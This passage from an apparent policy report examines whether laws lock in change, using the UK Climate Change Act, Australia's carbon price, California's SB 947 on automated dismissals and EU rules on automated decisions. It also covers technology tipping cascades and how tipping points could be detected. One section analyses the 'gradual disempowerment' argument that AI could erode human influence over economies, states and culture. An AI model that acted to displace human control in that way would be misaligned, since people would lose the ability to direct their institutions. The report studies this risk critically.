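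Similar laws also follow one another when the same pressure produces them all. Suppose half of all states worry about AI. A worried state has an 80 per cent chance of passing each of two laws, an unworried state has a 20 per cent chance, and neither law affects the other. Among states with the first law, 68 per cent will also have the second, compared with 32 per cent of the rest. Comparing the two groups would wrongly suggest that the first law more than doubled the chance of the second. There is stronger evidence that the first law helped the second pass if the second reuses the first's text, or if an institution that the first law created pushed for the second.

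### The UK Climate Change Act

Farmer and colleagues treat the Climate Change Act of 2008 as a shift because it changed the conditions under which later governments decide on climate policy. A small group from campaign organisations, universities and Parliament drafted it, and it passed almost unanimously. Mealy and colleagues list what helped lead to it: years of campaigning, David Cameron's use of climate change to improve the Conservatives' image, the Stern Review's argument that early action was the cheapest option, and an ambitious environment secretary in David Miliband. They concede that causality is difficult to prove, but the cross-party consensus existed before the Act did.

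The Act committed the UK to cutting greenhouse gas emissions by 80 per cent from 1990 levels by 2050, whatever other countries did. Theresa May's Conservative government later raised the target to net zero. Ministers must also set a legal limit on emissions, known as a carbon budget, for each five-year period. They set it long in advance, on what Beament, in *Government commits to 87% cut in UK's climate emissions by 2040*, calls a strict timetable. The seventh budget was due by the end of June 2026 and covers 2038 to 2042. Ed Miliband, as energy secretary, proposed 535 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, or 107 million a year, about 87 per cent below the 1990 level (Miliband, 2026). The timetable matters politically because even a government that would rather avoid the subject has to propose a limit to Parliament and defend it.

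The Climate Change Committee, an independent expert body, advises on the level of each carbon budget. Its designers had the Bank of England's monetary policy committee in mind, but that committee sets interest rates, whereas the Climate Change Committee can only advise and report. Ministers followed its advice on the seventh budget, but MPs on the ESNZ Committee, which scrutinises energy policy, criticise the government for failing to act on the Climate Change Committee's recommendations for adapting to climate change.

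Ministers who fall short can also be challenged in court. In July 2022, and again in May 2024, the High Court ruled that the government's plans for meeting its carbon budgets were unlawful, and ministers had to write new ones. The judges decided whether the plans met the Act's requirements, without choosing any climate policy themselves. The Act thus gave campaigners a legal means of challenging the government that a political promise would not have given them.

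Farmer and colleagues credit the Act with inspiring the long-term target and the ratchet mechanism in the Paris Agreement, and in 2019 they named New Zealand, Chile and Sweden as countries looking at similar approaches. In *The Conservatives have traded conservation for a scorched earth policy*, Heylings, a Liberal Democrat MP arguing against repeal, claims that over 60 countries have adopted such legislation. The figure is hard to interpret, because a law that only sets a target resembles the Act much less than one with budgets and a committee. Some of those countries would probably have legislated anyway after signing the Paris Agreement.

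British carbon dioxide emissions fell sharply in the decade after 2008. It is unclear how much of the fall was due to the Act, and Lockwood (2021) warns that focusing on the Act can hide the lasting importance of the European Union's climate rules, which applied in Britain over the same years.

### The Act's political standing in 2026

The House of Commons approved the seventh carbon budget on 24 June 2026. TheyWorkForYou's *Draft Carbon Budget Order 2026* (2026) gives the result as 329 to 93, with all 85 Conservatives and all 6 Reform UK members who took part voting against. (Ayes and Noes' *How do MPs vote on Environment / Climate?* gives 332 to 94.) UK Parliament's *Carbon Budget Order 2026* (2026) records that the government had lost a vote in the House of Lords a day earlier, when peers voted by 61 to 60 to add a statement of regret that the budget would raise energy prices and speed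 up deindustrialisation. Such an amendment does not block the order.

Both opposition parties want to go further. The Independent's *Tories pledge to scrap landmark climate legislation in favour of ‘cheap’ energy* reports that the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, has promised to replace the Act with an energy strategy. Lynch's *Reform vows to scrap 25 EU laws* reports that Reform UK's Treasury spokesman has included "the net-zero order" in a list of 25 regulations the party would repeal immediately on entering government. UK Parliament's *Ten Minute Rule Motion* (2026) lists a Conservative motion to repeal the whole Act on the Commons agenda for 2 September 2026. Heylings writes that the party dropped the motion the night before, possibly because its proposer had just become shadow energy secretary and the procedure is meant for backbenchers.

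Lockwood had already argued in *The Political Sustainability of Climate Policy* (2013) that locking in a commitment legally does not guarantee that it is locked in politically. The paper found some policy feedback, especially among businesses, but not enough to protect the Act from conflict between the parties. In *The political sustainability of climate policy revisited* (University of Sussex, 2025), Lockwood argues that the consensus on climate change, which lasted until 2023, spared the Act any serious challenge and made it look more robust than it was. Some commentators had believed instead that the Act helped to maintain the consensus.

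Gillard (2016) dates the change much earlier, writing that the "competitive consensus" behind the Act fell away soon after the 2010 election. The two accounts are compatible if the parties stopped trying to outdo each other after 2010 but did not turn against the Act until more than a decade later. On either account, the Act was largely a result of the political agreement that people thought it had helped cause.

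The Act nominally has many beneficiaries. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Energy security, jobs and investment boost through climate action* cites an estimate that the net zero economy supported over a million jobs and added £105 billion to the British economy in 2025. But most of those jobs depend more directly on subsidies, planning decisions and the falling price of equipment than on the Act's 2050 target, so a heat pump installer may not know that the Act has anything to do with the job.

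So the committee and the timetable have worked as intended through several changes of government, but the Act's beneficiaries have not kept the Conservatives' support for it. Repeal would take only a simple majority, as passing the Act did, because no British Parliament can bind its successors. The statute itself therefore adds almost no hysteresis. Anything that would be hard to undo is in the power stations, supply chains and habits that have developed since 2008.

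### Australia's carbon price

Australia's Parliament passed a carbon price in November 2011, and from July 2012 the country's largest emitters paid 23 Australian dollars for each tonne of emissions. The Labor government spent much of the revenue on income tax cuts and higher pensions. The opposition under Tony Abbott made repeal a central promise of its 2013 election campaign, won, and repealed the price in July 2014.

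The tax cuts and pensions did not win the carbon price the millions of defenders they should have, because Abbott promised to keep both and abolish only the price that funded them. Households that believed him could expect to keep their compensation and get cheaper electricity too. Compensation builds support for a policy only if people expect to lose it when the policy ends.

Other parts of the package lasted longer, including the Clean Energy Finance Corporation, which invests public money in clean energy projects, and the Climate Change Authority, an advisory body much like the British committee. Abbott's government tried to abolish both but lacked the votes in the Senate. Unlike a carbon price, a public lender also has clients who would notice if it closed.

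The comparison with Britain is only suggestive. The Climate Change Act imposed no direct charge on anyone and began with the main opposition party's support, while the Australian carbon price imposed a direct charge and began without that support. With two countries and at least two differences, we cannot tell which difference mattered more. Canada offers some support for the explanation that direct charges make a law harder to keep. Its federal government ended the carbon charge on consumers in April 2025, even though most of the revenue had gone back to households in regular payments.

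### Which policy should come first

Experiences like Australia's led some researchers to ask whether the order of policies matters. In *Winning coalitions for climate policy* (2015), Meckling, Kelsey and colleagues recommend supporting clean industries first and pricing carbon later. Support creates firms and workers who gain from stricter rules, and as the technology gets cheaper, stricter rules cost everyone else less. Most of the places they studied that had priced carbon had supported renewable energy first.

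That pattern fits the theory, but it would also appear if governments that care about the climate did the popular things first. Starting with benefits is neither necessary nor sufficient for a lasting carbon price. Finland and Sweden began taxing carbon in 1990 and 1991, when the wind and solar industries were still small, and they still tax it. Australia began requiring electricity retailers to buy renewable power in 2001, a decade before its carbon price, but the industry this created was not strong enough to keep the price in place. Starting with benefits is probably still good advice for a government that expects a fight.

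Rules that reserve decisions for people are at a disadvantage here because their costs fall on employers, who know exactly what they are paying. The benefits go to people spared a wrong decision, most of whom will never learn that a human reviewer prevented it. On the sequencing argument, such rules should come with something that a specific group would miss, such as paid training posts or licensed reviewing jobs. Failing that, they need an organisation that already speaks for the people affected, as the unions did in California.

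### California's rule on dismissals

In September 2025 the California legislature passed SB 7, the "No Robo Bosses Act", which would have regulated how employers use automated decision systems. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 13 October. According to HR Dive, he objected to its "unfocused notification requirements". According to Mintz's *Newsom Nixes No Robo Bosses Act* (2025), he also considered some of the uses "partially covered" by forthcoming privacy regulations. Here one rule made another less likely, because once a legislature has acted on a problem, opponents of the next bill can argue that it has done enough.

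State senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, then introduced SB 947, a narrower bill with the same name. Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. Its final terms, described in National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’*, are narrower still than those of the June draft, described in California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026).

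| | SB 7, vetoed in 2025 | SB 947 in June 2026 | SB 947 as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main scope | Nearly all employment decisions, including hiring | Discipline, dismissal and removal from a platform | Discipline and dismissal |
| Workers covered | Employees and contractors | Employees and contractors | Employees |
| Notice to workers | Before and after use | After use | After use |
| Reviewer's duty when the system is the main basis | Human input | An independent investigation | Corroboration |

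Under the final text, an employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss anyone. An employer who relies on one "primarily", a word the law does not define, must have a person corroborate the result. If the reviewer finds the output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it. The reviewer may corroborate the decision with the same data that the system used, or with other information such as personnel files and interviews. TechRadar's *California Governor Gavin Newsom signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026) overstates this requirement by saying that reviewers must bring their own evidence.

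The basic civil penalty is 500 dollars per violation. If a proper review takes an hour of a manager's time and costs 60 dollars, an employer with a one in ten chance of paying the penalty would save money on average by skipping it. But public prosecutors can also seek punitive damages, and once someone has shown that an employer used such a system in a decision, the employer has to prove compliance.

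SB 947 probably owes little to earlier rules. National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* describes two other workplace laws from the same session, and PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human* reports that the governor signed 13 bills on the same day. The number of laws passed together suggests a common cause. CBS News' *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks* quotes Newsom on the "absence of federal leadership", and Engadget's *California's new law bans companies from relying on AI to fire workers* suggests that complaints from Meta employees about biased layoff software may have played a part. The failed 2025 bill helped somewhat, because it left its author with a draft and a list of the governor's objections.

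The new laws could still make later ones easier. SB 947, sponsored by the California Federation of Labor Unions, gives the federation's members something to bargain with, because employers can avoid its requirements only through a union contract that explicitly waives them and protects workers from algorithmic discrimination. A companion law, SB 951, requires employers to declare when a mass layoff is wholly or substantially due to automation, and a state agency will publish summaries. If the numbers are large, campaigners for stricter laws will have official figures to cite.

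SB 947 reserves the decision to dismiss a worker for a person. That preserves a human role, but it does not stop an employer from replacing its staff with AI. Two of the other laws come closer to reserving work itself. One bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgement, and the other prohibits lawyers from fully handing over core legal work to AI.

### Automated decisions in European law

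Europe has the longest chain of such rules. A French law of 1978 prohibited courts from basing judgments of a person's behaviour on automated processing. The European Union extended the idea to other important decisions in its Data Protection Directive of 1995 and kept it in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that other laws authorise, but under the first two a person can still demand human intervention.

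In this case the earlier rules helped the later ones, because each new text reused the concepts of the one before. The EU's Court of Justice also widened the rule in December 2023. It held that a credit agency's score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it, so a bank cannot escape Article 22 just by having an employee sign the refusal. A 2024 directive on platform work goes further and requires a human to make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. Member states have until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law.

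Article 14 of the EU's 2024 AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment or credit scoring, to design them so that people can understand their limits, override their output and stop them. Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

An amending law postponed these duties before they took effect. The date for uses like recruitment moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the date for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The European Commission had argued, fairly, that companies could not comply while the technical standards were unfinished. But employers will go on buying and installing recruitment systems during the 16-month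 delay, and each one that was not designed for human oversight adds to the number of firms with a reason to ask for another delay.

Britain inherited Article 22 when it left the EU, but Parliament has since loosened it, despite forty years of rules that built on one another. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows most solely automated decisions as long as people can contest them and obtain human intervention. It keeps the stricter rules mainly for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. Reform UK's list of regulations to repeal includes the GDPR as well as the net-zero order.

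### Therapists and screenwriters

Several American states limited AI in mental health care in 2025. The strictest law, in Illinois, prohibits AI from conducting therapy or making therapeutic decisions independently, but lets licensed professionals use it for administrative work. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $10,000. Nevada prohibits companies from presenting an AI system as capable of providing mental health care. Utah regulates mental health chatbots, mainly through disclosure and privacy rules, so its law reserves no work for human therapists.

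All three states legislated within about six months. Shared alarm about chatbots explains this better than imitation does, because the states had little time to learn from each other's results and their laws differ a good deal in design. If any of the laws lasts, licensing may be the reason. Therapists are an organised profession with a livelihood at stake and a state board that already enforces the boundaries of their work. Their stake also gives critics grounds to object, since a rule that protects patients from bad advice also protects therapists from cheap competition, and some of the harm falls on people who cannot afford a therapist.

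The Writers Guild of America won its AI protections by striking for 148 days in 2023. Under the resulting agreement with the Hollywood studios, AI cannot count as a writer and its output cannot count as literary material, so a studio cannot use a machine-written draft to reduce a writer's credit or pay. Writers may use AI with the studio's consent, but the studio cannot require them to and must tell them when material it gives them came from AI. The agreement does not prohibit studios from generating scripts with AI.

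The actors' union, which struck against the same studios that summer, won rules on digital replicas in November 2023. The writers' deal may have helped by showing what the studios would accept, but both unions were responding to the same technology and employers. Unlike a statute, a contract also expires. The writers' agreement ran until 1 May 2026, so the guild had to be ready to bargain for its clauses again less than three years after winning them. Frequent bargaining suits a union whose members are still hard to replace, but if AI makes them easier to replace, a strike threatens the studios less and the union gets worse terms at each renewal.

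### Whether a required reviewer changes anything

Under any of these rules, the person required may simply approve what the machine proposes. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had denied over 300,000 claims in two months using a system that flagged them for rejection, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account. In Poland, job centre clerks could overrule software that sorted unemployed people into categories, but did so in fewer than 1 in 100 cases. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 such policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight expected of them. Green also worries that requiring oversight makes a flawed system look legitimate and shifts the blame for its errors to the reviewer.

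Other reviewers do change outcomes. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call screeners use a computed risk score to help decide which reports of child neglect to investigate. For a time, a technical fault made some scores wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found that the screeners were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, although they did not know about the fault. They also had other information, including what the caller had told them.

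Overruling an algorithm can change outcomes without improving them. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied American judges who could overrule a risk algorithm in bail decisions. About 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and the rest did better.

For this reason, the share of decisions that reviewers overturn is a poor measure of their worth. If 50 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, a reviewer who approves everything leaves 50 errors. One who overturns 50 at random will on average correct 2 or 3 errors and introduce 47 or 48 new ones, leaving 95. One who overturns 30 wrong recommendations and 20 right ones leaves 40. The last two reviewers have the same overturn rate, but only the second leaves fewer errors than approving everything would. An employer or regulator could tell them apart by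 adding known errors to the queue and counting how many each reviewer catches, which is roughly what the fault in Allegheny County did by accident.

On this evidence, the change from "independent investigation" to corroboration in SB 947 may matter more than the reduction in scope. A reviewer who looks only at the data behind a score is unlikely to notice that the data are wrong, whereas one who interviews the employee has the kind of separate information the call screeners had. The change could also affect whether the law survives. If reviewers approve everything, employers have a good argument for repeal, since the reviews cost money and alter nothing. If reviewers regularly catch mistakes, the unions can point to people who kept their jobs because of the law.

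## How change in one system sets off change in another

A worker in California who keeps a job because of the new rule on dismissals may continue paying union dues, and the union may spend them on defending the rule. The effect passes from law to employment to politics and back to law. Climate researchers study similar chains between industries. In a tipping cascade, one system crosses its tipping point and pushes another past its own. Often the connection is weaker, and change in one system only brings the next closer to its tipping point.

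### From car batteries to wind and solar power

Alkemade and colleagues describe how batteries spread from consumer electronics to buses and cars, and then to long-haul trucks and electricity storage. Each new use increased production, which made batteries cheaper for the next. Cheaper storage helps wind and solar power in particular, because their output depends on the weather.

Eker, Lenton and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Cross-system interactions for positive tipping cascades* that batteries make up about 30 per cent of the total cost of renewable power, so growth in electric car sales could make that power cheaper by lowering battery costs. Electric cars made up 18 per cent of new car sales worldwide in 2023, according to the OECD's *Leveraging positive tipping points in the race to net zero* (2025). If that share reached 60 per cent by 2030, battery production would grow tenfold and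 battery costs could fall by 60 per cent. Projects that companies had already announced would expand production capacity only fourfold, which at the same learning rate implies a fall of about 42 per cent.

This difference could decide whether the power sector tips. Suppose that renewable power with storage costs 100 a unit, including 30 for batteries, and that gas power costs 85. If battery costs fall by 42 per cent, renewable power costs 87, which is still too expensive. If they fall by 60 per cent, it costs 82, and buyers switch. The extra car sales make this difference only if gas power costs between 82 and 87. If gas power cost 95, buyers would switch even after the smaller fall, and if it cost 70, they would not switch after either. A link like this therefore sets off a cascade only when the second system is already close to its threshold.

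The effect of cheaper power on car sales is weaker. If electricity accounts for a tenth of the cost of owning an electric car, an 18 per cent cut in the price of electricity makes the car less than 2 per cent cheaper to own. Electric cars can also help the grid, because owners can feed power back from parked cars when demand is high. The OECD notes that car batteries whose capacity has dropped below 80 per cent can still store electricity for the grid.

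The evidence for later links in the chain consists of projections. Producers make green hydrogen by using renewable power to split water in devices called electrolysers, so cheaper power lowers its cost. They can turn the hydrogen into ammonia for fertiliser. Eker and colleagues estimate that requiring fertiliser makers to use 25 per cent green ammonia would create demand for almost 100 gigawatts of electrolysers and cut the devices' capital cost by about 70 per cent, which would also help steelmakers and shipping companies. Alkemade and colleagues report that green hydrogen currently costs two to three times as much as conventional hydrogen.

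### The model of power, heating, cars and trucks

The main quantitative evidence for cascades comes from a model of electricity, home heating, cars and trucks by Femke Nijsse and colleagues. According to the University of Exeter's *Clean technology mandates can slash prices and carbon emissions to spark cascade*, the model covers over 70 countries and simulates how investors and consumers choose between technologies based on cost, availability and past preferences. The researchers compared subsidies, carbon taxes and mandates. The mandates end coal power by 2035 in developed countries and by 2045 in developing ones. They also require clean technology's share of sales to rise to 100 per cent by 2035 for cars and heating appliances and by 2040 for trucks.

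Mandates worked best in all four sectors and cut emissions there by at least 75 per cent in 2050. The published figures for how much sooner mandates bring change measure different things.

| Policy | Outcome | Change in timing | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandates | Clean technology becomes cheaper than fossil fuel technology | Up to 3 years earlier worldwide | University of Exeter |
| Coordinated policies, especially mandates, across the sectors | Tipping points in these sectors | 2 to 8 years earlier | Alkemade and colleagues |
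| Coal phase-out | Tipping points in heating and trucks | Up to 4 years earlier in some countries | University of Exeter |

*How a positive tipping point cascade in power, transport and heating* also reports that a coal phase-out or a car mandate can bring forward cost parity in other sectors by over a year in specific countries. This figure and the last row of the table isolate the effect of one sector on another. The range of two to eight years also includes each mandate's effect in its own sector, so it overstates the cascade.

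Global Tipping Points (2023) uses the term "super-leverage point" for an intervention designed to set off a cascade. Nijsse considers the car mandate the best candidate because it has the largest effect in its own sector and also helps the other three. That ranking depends on how strict each policy is. A mandate for 100 per cent of sales guarantees the result if governments enforce it, whereas buyers can turn down a subsidy. The publications are not independent of one another, since Nijsse and her co-author Simon Sharpe helped to write the OECD's paper. That paper questions whether the recent growth of clean technology is already self-propelling, because generous state support underlies it and has led to overcapacity.

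### Counter-effects and how to map them

Alkemade and colleagues mention two effects that can weaken a cascade. Electric cars and heat pumps can congest the grid, so new customers may have to wait until the operator expands it. Cheap renewable power can also cause a rebound effect by reducing the incentive to save energy. If insulating a house costs $8,000 and saves 4,000 kilowatt-hours a year, it pays for itself in 8 years at 25 cents per kilowatt-hour, but takes about 13 years at 15 cents. Households that don't insulate keep using electricity that could have powered cars.

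The OECD points out that renewable power displaces no fossil fuel if demand for electricity grows at least as fast. In 2024, new solar power met only 40 per cent of the growth in demand worldwide. *How a positive tipping point cascade in power, transport and heating* names limited land, limited storage and curtailment as further obstacles. Curtailment happens when grid operators turn down wind or solar plants because the network cannot use their output.

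Researchers often leave out the effects of one system on another. In *A dynamic systems approach to harness the potential of social tipping*, Eker, Wilson and colleagues (2023) categorised 36 publications and found that they tend to cover single systems, focus on the feedback that drives change, and rely on narrative evidence. They propose mapping both the feedback that drives change and the feedback that resists it, collecting data over time, and then simulating the whole system.

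Researchers often draw such a map as a causal loop diagram, listing the variables and drawing an arrow wherever one affects another. A plus sign on an arrow means the two variables change in the same direction, and a minus sign means they change in opposite directions. A loop with an even number of minus signs is reinforcing, and a loop with an odd number is balancing. For example, more electric cars mean longer waits for grid connections (plus), and longer waits mean fewer new electric cars (minus), so this loop is balancing.

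A diagram can show which feedback loops are possible, but not how strong they are. Researchers can find candidate links by asking experts and reviewing the literature, then test them against historical cases and time series. A simulation can then show whether the reinforcing loops outweigh the balancing ones. Eker and colleagues (2024) also suggest sorting links by their scale, their speed and who can influence them. Their own diagrams deliberately include only amplifying links, so they cannot show how likely a cascade is.

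### Gradual disempowerment as a cascade

Kulveit and colleagues make an argument about AI with the same structure. They argue that economies, states and cultures depend on human work and thought, which gives people influence over them. This dependence is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it. Even under murderous regimes, it left people some influence and caused systems that failed to meet basic needs to collapse.

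AI could end that dependence, and people who lose influence in one system could then lose it in the others. Companies that earn more by replacing people could spend more on shaping policy and public opinion, and the resulting policies would let them earn still more. The evidence for this claimed cascade varies considerably between steps.

AI's effect on employment can be measured. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that insist on strict human oversight to lose to firms that do not, because AI is easy to copy, does not tire and is subject to few of the taxes and rules that apply to employing people. The cost comparisons earlier in this report support part of this argument. Kulveit and colleagues also argue that firms and workers will stop investing in skills as soon as they expect AI to take over, which would speed up the replacement, but they do not measure this effect.

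To link wages to consumption, they cite labour's share of American GDP, about 60 per cent, and consumer spending's share, about 70 per cent. These figures don't show how much consumption falls when wages do. Consumer spending equal to at least 10 per cent of GDP must be funded from other sources, such as profits, benefits or borrowing. Labour's share has also been less stable than they suggest. Karabarbounis and Neiman (2014), in *The Global Decline of the Labor Share*, found that it had fallen in most countries since the early 1980s. Over the same decades, consumer spending rose as a share of American GDP. The link therefore seems weak for moderate changes in wages, but this evidence is a poor guide to what would happen if wages nearly disappeared.

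Kulveit and colleagues argue that a state that lives mainly on taxes from AI profits has little incentive to represent its citizens. Oil states offer only a partial test of this, because they still need their people's labour. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) compared 113 countries and found that those dependent on oil exports tended to be less democratic. But *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo, 2011) followed countries over much longer periods and found no general tendency for resource income to make them less democratic. Norway, for example, was a stable democracy before it found oil and remained one.

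Political scientists have measured the link from wealth to policy, but not for AI companies in particular. *Testing Theories of American Politics* (Gilens and Page, 2014) examined 1,779 policy questions and found that affluent Americans and business groups had substantial influence, while average citizens had almost no independent influence. Affluent and average citizens wanted the same thing on most questions, which makes their influence hard to separate.

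The links through culture have the least support. Alkemade and colleagues cite research in which chatbots effectively challenged conspiracy beliefs, so AI can change individual minds. So far there are only arguments that AI-made culture will alter what whole societies want or help governments prevent citizens from organising.

If people lost influence in the economy, culture and government at the same time, this would not prove a cascade, in which one loss sets off the others. Better AI could reduce people's influence in each system separately, just as shared alarm can lead several states to pass similar laws. Protecting elections would also help to protect jobs in a cascade, but if AI is a common cause, each system needs its own protection.

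### Objections and replies

Pensioners are the hardest case for the claim that institutions serve people because they need people's work. Pensioners supply little labour but have considerable political influence in most democracies, so votes, courts and a sense of obligation evidently affect what institutions do. Defenders of the claim can reply that pensioners live among workers who expect to grow old, and that the state still depends on those workers. The disagreement is therefore about whether votes would still bind a state that needed almost nobody's work, and no democracy has yet been in that position.

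People might also notice what was happening and stop it. Kulveit and colleagues reply that pressures in one system spill over into others. A state that tries to protect jobs, for example, faces lobbying from the companies that profit from replacing workers. 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, adds in its profile *Gradual disempowerment* that the success of early adopters encourages their competitors to follow. These are reasons to expect coordination to be difficult, but they do not show that it would fail. Recent laws on automated decisions are evidence that legislatures can still act, though those laws passed while people still did most of the work.

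Under the principle of comparative advantage, trade can benefit both sides because even a worse producer can gain by specialising in what it does least badly. An economist might argue from this that people will always have work, but the principle does not guarantee a wage that someone can live on. Kulveit and colleagues warn that AI systems could outbid people for land and energy, making necessities unaffordable while output grows.

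80,000 Hours lists two objections that are harder to settle. The first is that advanced AI will help people solve the problem. It may, but an AI adviser helps whoever directs it, so the outcome depends largely on whether ordinary citizens have advisers as capable as those of companies and governments. Kulveit and colleagues themselves suggest developing AI delegates that represent people's interests. The second objection is that losing power might not be a catastrophe if AI systems managed society well. Kulveit and colleagues answer that people would lose the ability to direct resources towards their own ends even if living standards never fell. This is a value judgement that someone who cares only about living standards can reasonably reject.

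Kulveit and colleagues concede that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. That might also count against working on the problem, but it doesn't show that the problem is unreal.

### A cascade that protects human roles

A reinforcing loop can amplify change in either direction. If job losses reduce tax revenue, workers' political influence and their legal protection, and this leads to more job losses, then secure jobs should increase all three. If these links are too weak to restore human roles, they are probably also too weak to eliminate those roles without some other pressure. Replacement is still more likely than restoration, because improvements in AI keep pushing towards it.

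The strength of a link is the percentage change it produces in the next variable when the previous one changes by 1 per cent. Multiplying the strengths around the loop gives the loop gain. The loop can sustain itself only if the gain exceeds 1, which requires the link strengths to average more than 1. Four links of 0.8 give a gain of only 0.41.

The link from employment to revenue may fall well short of that. Suppose wages make up 60 per cent of national income and the state taxes them at 30 per cent, while profits make up the other 40 per cent and the state taxes them at 15 per cent.

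| Effect of an extra 1 in wages on profits | Strength of the link to revenue | Average strength the other three links need |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 1.10 |
| Profits fall by 1 | 0.375 | 1.39 |
| Profits fall by 2 | 0 | No strength is enough |

If AI becomes so productive that keeping a person in work costs more than twice the person's wage in lost profits, secure employment reduces tax revenue. 80,000 Hours reports that Kulveit and colleagues suggest progressive taxes on revenue from AI, but taxing AI more heavily creates a different problem. In the example, raising the tax on profits to 30 per cent would bring in more money, but the state would no longer gain when income moved from profits to wages. The tax could pay for generous benefits while weakening the dependence on workers that Kulveit and colleagues say gives people influence.

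The link from revenue to political influence works only if governments see workers as the source of their money and respond to them for that reason. The link from influence to law is uneven because a bill needs a majority. A little more influence can pass a bill that is two votes short, but not one that is fifty short. The link from law to employment requires rules that keep people in work, and California's rule on dismissals does not do that by itself.

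Other routes can add to the gain. Employed people can join unions, which gives them influence that does not depend on taxes. Laws can also change norms by signalling what society approves of. Eker and colleagues cite studies that found this effect for compulsory voting in Switzerland, same-sex marriage in the United States and social distancing in Britain. If the tax route had a gain of 0.4 and the union route 0.7, the total would be 1.1, enough for the loop to sustain itself.

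However, protecting human roles can encourage employers to replace people. Eker and colleagues' archetype of a cascade, the Industrial Revolution in Britain, began when high wages spurred inventors to substitute energy for labour. If every 1 per cent rise in employment made people expensive enough for employers to hand 0.3 per cent of the work back to AI, the gain of 1.1 would drop to 0.8 and the cascade would stall. Paid training could prevent this if it raised workers' productivity by more than the protection raised their cost.

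## What evidence would show a tipping point

A cascade that removes or protects human roles needs at least one system with a real threshold, and nobody has yet measured a threshold for delegation. Four conditions can each serve as a test for a tipping point: more than one stable state, abrupt change, change driven by internal feedback, and limited reversibility. Milkoreit and colleagues drew these conditions from the literature, and Eker and colleagues adopt them in their 2023 review.

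### Four tests

A system has more than one stable state if it can settle at different levels under the same conditions. Suppose two insurance offices have the same software, prices and caseload. If one keeps returning to 10 per cent delegation to AI after small disturbances and the other to 80 per cent, their histories probably explain the difference. It is hard to establish that the offices are alike, though, since an unnoticed difference between their managers could produce the same pattern.

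In *Criticality and critical agency in societal tipping processes towards sustainability*, Smith, Folke and colleagues (2026) doubt that alternative stable states describe most societies well. Societies keep evolving, so a small event may send them down one of several open-ended paths. Smith and colleagues therefore propose estimating "criticality", the likelihood that a society will tip, instead of looking for a fixed point. That is reasonable for a whole economy, which keeps changing. But almost any history could have gone differently, so a claim that something tipped is much harder to refute if it doesn't require stable states. Testing for stable states is still workable in an office that researchers follow for a year or two.

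A change is abrupt when it is large relative to its cause. Abrams and colleagues point out that an ice sheet takes millennia to collapse, which is slow for people but abrupt compared with the time it took to form. If delegation to AI doubles in a year while the price of AI halves, the change is fast but not necessarily abrupt. It would be abrupt if most 5 per cent price cuts raised delegation by one or two percentage points and one raised it by forty.

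To show internal feedback, researchers have to find that some people delegate to AI because others do. Colleagues who start using AI in the same month may be responding to the same manager rather than to each other. An employer could test this by giving AI to randomly chosen staff and checking whether their colleagues then ask for it more often than staff in offices where nobody received it. For the change to sustain itself, each new user would have to lead at least one more person to start.

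Abrams and colleagues prefer the word persistence to irreversibility, because systems differ in how hard they are to restore. Nobody can rebuild an ice sheet, restoring a lake is possible but expensive, and users can abandon a communication platform if they coordinate. A change passes the test if the system does not go back by itself once the original cause has gone. An example is a firm that could rehire people after AI became more expensive but does not.

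### Why an S-shaped curve is not enough

The earlier growth curve had no threshold but still involved feedback. An S-shaped curve can also appear without feedback. Suppose each of 1,000 employers starts using AI when the price drops below that employer's limit, and these limits follow a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 20. The price falls by 1 a month.

| Price of AI | Employers using it |
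|---|---|
| 140 | 2% |
| 120 | 16% |
| 100 | 50% |
| 80 | 84% |
| 60 | 98% |

These figures form a smooth S when plotted against time, but the system fails all four tests. Only one level of use is possible at each price. Each price cut of 1 adds at most 2 per cent of employers. Employers do not respond to one another, so there is no feedback. If the price returned to 120, use would fall back to 16 per cent.

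Researchers sometimes treat an S-curve as evidence of a threshold. When Abrams and colleagues compare examples of tipping, the only evidence of threshold behaviour they list for electric cars is an "S-curve". But they deny that smartphones, which also followed an S-curve, had a sharp threshold.

### Critical slowing down

Ideally, researchers would detect a threshold before a system crossed it. The main method relies on critical slowing down. As the balancing feedback that holds a system in place weakens, the system takes longer to recover from each shock. Let y be the distance from the resting state and λ the recovery rate:

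dy/dt = −λy.

After a time t, a fraction e^(−λt) of the shock remains. If λ is low, much of last month's shock remains this month, so successive readings are similar. When small random shocks keep arriving, the correlation between readings one month apart is e^(−λ), and the variance is proportional to 1/λ.

| Recovery rate λ per month | Time to recover from three quarters of a shock | Correlation between monthly readings | Variance (first row = 1) |
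|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.8 months | 0.61 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 4.6 months | 0.74 | 1.7 |
| 0.1 | 13.9 months | 0.90 | 5 |

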